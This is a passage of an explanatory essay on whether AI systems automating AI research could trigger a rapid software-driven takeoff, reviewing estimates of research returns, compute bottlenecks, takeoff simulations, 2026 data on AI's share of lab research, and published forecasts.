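The ranges are 90% intervals. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, gives that estimate a standard error of 0.15, so a true value of 1 would not be surprising. Only SAT solvers have an interval entirely above 1, and they have little in common with language models. The DeepMind report concludes that returns high enough for hyperbolic growth are plausible but unproven. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, summarises the same results as roughly 1.25.

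Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values, which Chan and colleagues cite, run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

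All these estimates have serious weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that detailed records of software progress over time are rare. Erdil and colleagues also warn that they couldn't correct for the possibility that rapid progress in a field attracts researchers, in which case the data can't show how much of the progress the researchers caused. Ho and Whitfill think targeted experiments would be more useful than further analysis of the old data.

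Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put $r$ above 1. Such a conclusion depends on many judgements. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), for example, starts from an estimate for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

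| Consideration | Value of $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves models further | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Without the doubling in the second row, the same steps would give about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2 as a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With a factor of 1.7, the final value would be almost exactly 1.

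The estimated range for $r$ is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that $r$ is above 1. This seems reasonable, because the evidence leans slightly towards acceleration but not enough to support a confident forecast.

### Compute, slow experiments and physical limits

In the simple model, AI labour is the only input to research, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

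How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. As in the earlier example with information and labour, if the elasticity were 0.5 and compute stayed fixed, even unlimited AI labour would only double research effort. If the elasticity were 1, 900 times as much labour would increase research effort 30-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two are substitutes, which leaves open the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In their second model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. According to Chan and colleagues, the available data suggest that software alone could not produce an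 explosion under the second model.

Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better AI researchers might learn to do so more reliably. But some improvements only help at large scale, as the comparison of transformers with older networks suggests.

Some steps also take time regardless of how many researchers there are. A frontier training run can last three months or more. If every generation of AI needed such a run, ten generations would take at least two and a half years. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, or by using more efficient algorithms to shorten the runs.

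AI may also be much better at some parts of research than at others. Suppose a model spends half its compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient makes the whole model 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that process could double the model's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates until the part that hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck. They also think AI might accelerate at tasks that are easy to check, such as optimizing code, but not at most other work.

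Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI agents can generate their own data in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but new data in biology still requires slow laboratory work.

Finally, software can't improve forever on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person learns with the equivalent of about $10^{24}$ FLOP in a lifetime. If the first AI able to automate AI research took $10^{28}$ FLOP to train, algorithms could become 10,000 times as efficient before they matched human learning. They could also surpass it, since people live for only a few decades and spend little of that time studying their profession. Davidson and Houlden therefore put the limit at between a million-fold and $10^{16}$-fold improvement, though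 they admit to a fair amount of guesswork.

### How fast a takeoff would be after full automation

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research while the amount of hardware stays constant. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as the person and thinks 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour.

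Having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up research by much less than 900-fold. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, the faster thinking speeds up software progress only 5.5-fold, because compute for experiments is limited. The extra researchers multiply that by only 2.8, because they also get in each other's way, so progress is 15 times as fast overall. Five AI researchers who answered a survey gave estimates equivalent to 10-fold or 28-fold, depending on the wording of the question. Davidson and Houlden settle on a more cautious median of 8-fold, with a range from 2 to 32.

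| Overall progress at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

GPT-2 came out three years before the first version of ChatGPT, which came out about three years before o3. Progress in a single year equal to that made in either of those periods would be a rapid takeoff by most definitions, especially since it would start from AI that already matched human researchers.

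Little of this speed has to come from accelerating feedback. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress and doubles every three months, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone would take 24 doublings. At eight times the usual pace, these would take nine months even without further acceleration.

With every parameter at its median value, including the gradual fall in $r$ as software approaches its limits, the 24 doublings take about 11 months. Progress speeds up for only about seven doublings and peaks roughly 15% above its initial pace. Most of the takeoff comes from the one-time jump when AI replaces human researchers. If $r$ stayed at 0.7 and the jump were still eightfold, the same progress would take about two and a half years. An $r$ below 1 rules out an unlimited explosion but still allows a takeoff that lasts only a few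 years.

In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden cautiously assume that hardware stays fixed, though it would probably keep growing and speed up progress. They also make the bolder assumption that nobody pauses to understand what the AI has done or to check that it is safe. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in 2026, so developers won't necessarily go as fast as the technology allows.

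### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

AI systems did much more AI research in 2026 than a year earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the shift from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of R&D work that Claude led, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

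That is a large increase for five months, but its effect on the pace of research may be small. If AI does 26% of the work instantly and people take as long as before on the other 74%, each researcher's output rises by only 35%. If AI does 90% of the work, output is ten times what it would be without AI. A rising share can therefore have little effect for a long time and then a very large one, as in the earlier example of an economy with 100 tasks. This calculation leaves out any additional work AI might do that nobody had time for. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so its percentages are rough.

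OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Such a system adds to research effort but falls well short of the full automation in Davidson and Houlden's model.

The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI also rose, from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that OpenAI considers the help valuable, but it doesn't measure how much faster the company's research goes.

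Measures of the quality of AI's research are more informative. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025's Claude models. According to Chan and colleagues, an automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

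Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. So far, they write, autonomous agents have found only the easy improvements. The same agents could therefore achieve less later than an early burst of discoveries suggests. But harder improvements may become easy for better models, so the supply of easy ones isn't fixed.

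#### Whether progress itself has sped up

If AI were already accelerating its own development, new models should improve faster. Ho and colleagues designed their combined benchmark score partly to detect this. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method, the best public models improved steadily through June 2026, even though AI's share of research rose enormously.

AI assistance could plausibly explain part of the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's internal data. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, researchers who work four times as fast double the pace of software progress, which raises the overall pace 1.5-fold. That is at the bottom of METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8, so something else, such as more compute, probably contributed too. People also tend to overestimate how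 much AI helps them, so the effect of AI assistance may be smaller than this estimate implies.

If Naam is right that AI has progressed much more slowly on OpenAI's real work than on tests, benchmark scores also overstate how much AI adds to research effort.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

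$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first quantity is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which equals $r$. Each grows an estimated threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. The last quantity is how much algorithmic progress raises capability. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points.

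The middle quantity, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort, and nobody has measured it well. The product exceeds 1 only if $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is greater than $1/6.5$, or about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Even if Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive since then, their productivity would have grown by only about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about twelve times as productive. The researchers conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

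This conclusion depends heavily on the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress, which covers only pre-training. The estimates for all of training are higher, and the table shows how they change the threshold if research effort still grows threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | $r$ | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
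| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The reported 9% is at the threshold if the gain is sixfold and above it if the gain is tenfold. This doesn't mean that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because the fourfold productivity figure is very likely too high and engineers' tasks are only part of research. Research effort has also probably grown faster than threefold recently, since OpenAI increased the share of its research compute used for AI coding 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower $r$ and raise the threshold again.

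In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The average since early 2025 may also hide an increase, because the newest points on the index could be adding far more to research than earlier ones did. Chan and colleagues likewise think AI systems haven't reached the threshold but that newer ones are probably approaching it.

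AI companies could reduce this uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. An easy first step would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

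### Who expects a rapid takeoff

The boldest detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its median forecast is eight months from an AI that matches the best human programmers to one far better than any human AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden think the scenario then takes about five more months to reach superintelligence in every field. *AI 2027* estimates how long people would need for each step without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed them up. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives roughly a 20% chance of an even faster intelligence explosion.

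| Forecast | What it predicts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | About 13 months from superhuman programmer to superintelligence | AI greatly speeds up each remaining step |
| Davidson and Houlden | A 60% chance of three years' progress within one year of full automation | A large initial speed-up, with $r$ probably near or above 1 |
| Chan and colleagues | An explosion is possible, and AI may do months-long research projects by mid-2028 | Past returns to research and recent trends in automation |
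| Experts in a METR pilot study | A 20% chance that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | Their own judgement |
| Superforecasters in the same study | An 8% chance of the same acceleration | Their own judgement |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of forecasting. The 20% and 60% figures are closer than they look, because Davidson and Houlden's 60% applies only after full automation, while the experts also had to consider whether full automation would happen by 2029. Someone who gave that a one-in-three chance could accept the 60% and still arrive at about 20% overall. The METR study also dates from August 2025, before most of the evidence about AI research agents.

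In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of Chan's co-authors, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help. His forecast is about automation, which would lead to a rapid takeoff only if the feedback were strong enough. Clark and the OpenAI co-author Jakub Pachocki know their companies' research well, but their employers are trying to automate it. Hinton, Bengio and most of the other co-authors work at universities or independent institutes, which makes the paper harder to dismiss as marketing.

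Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose scepticism Davidson and Houlden discuss, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. That is about two years of ordinary progress at the usual estimate of a threefold gain each year. The effect would be noticeable but far short of the million-fold improvement that Davidson and Houlden treat as their lower limit. At the other extreme, Bostrom considered a transition within days or weeks plausible, and Yudkowsky has allowed for seconds. Neither had data on AI systems that do AI research, because none existed when they wrote.

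Political opposition could also slow a takeoff that was technically possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that local resistance stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A takeoff driven only by software could run on existing chips, so such opposition would matter most if compute were the bottleneck.
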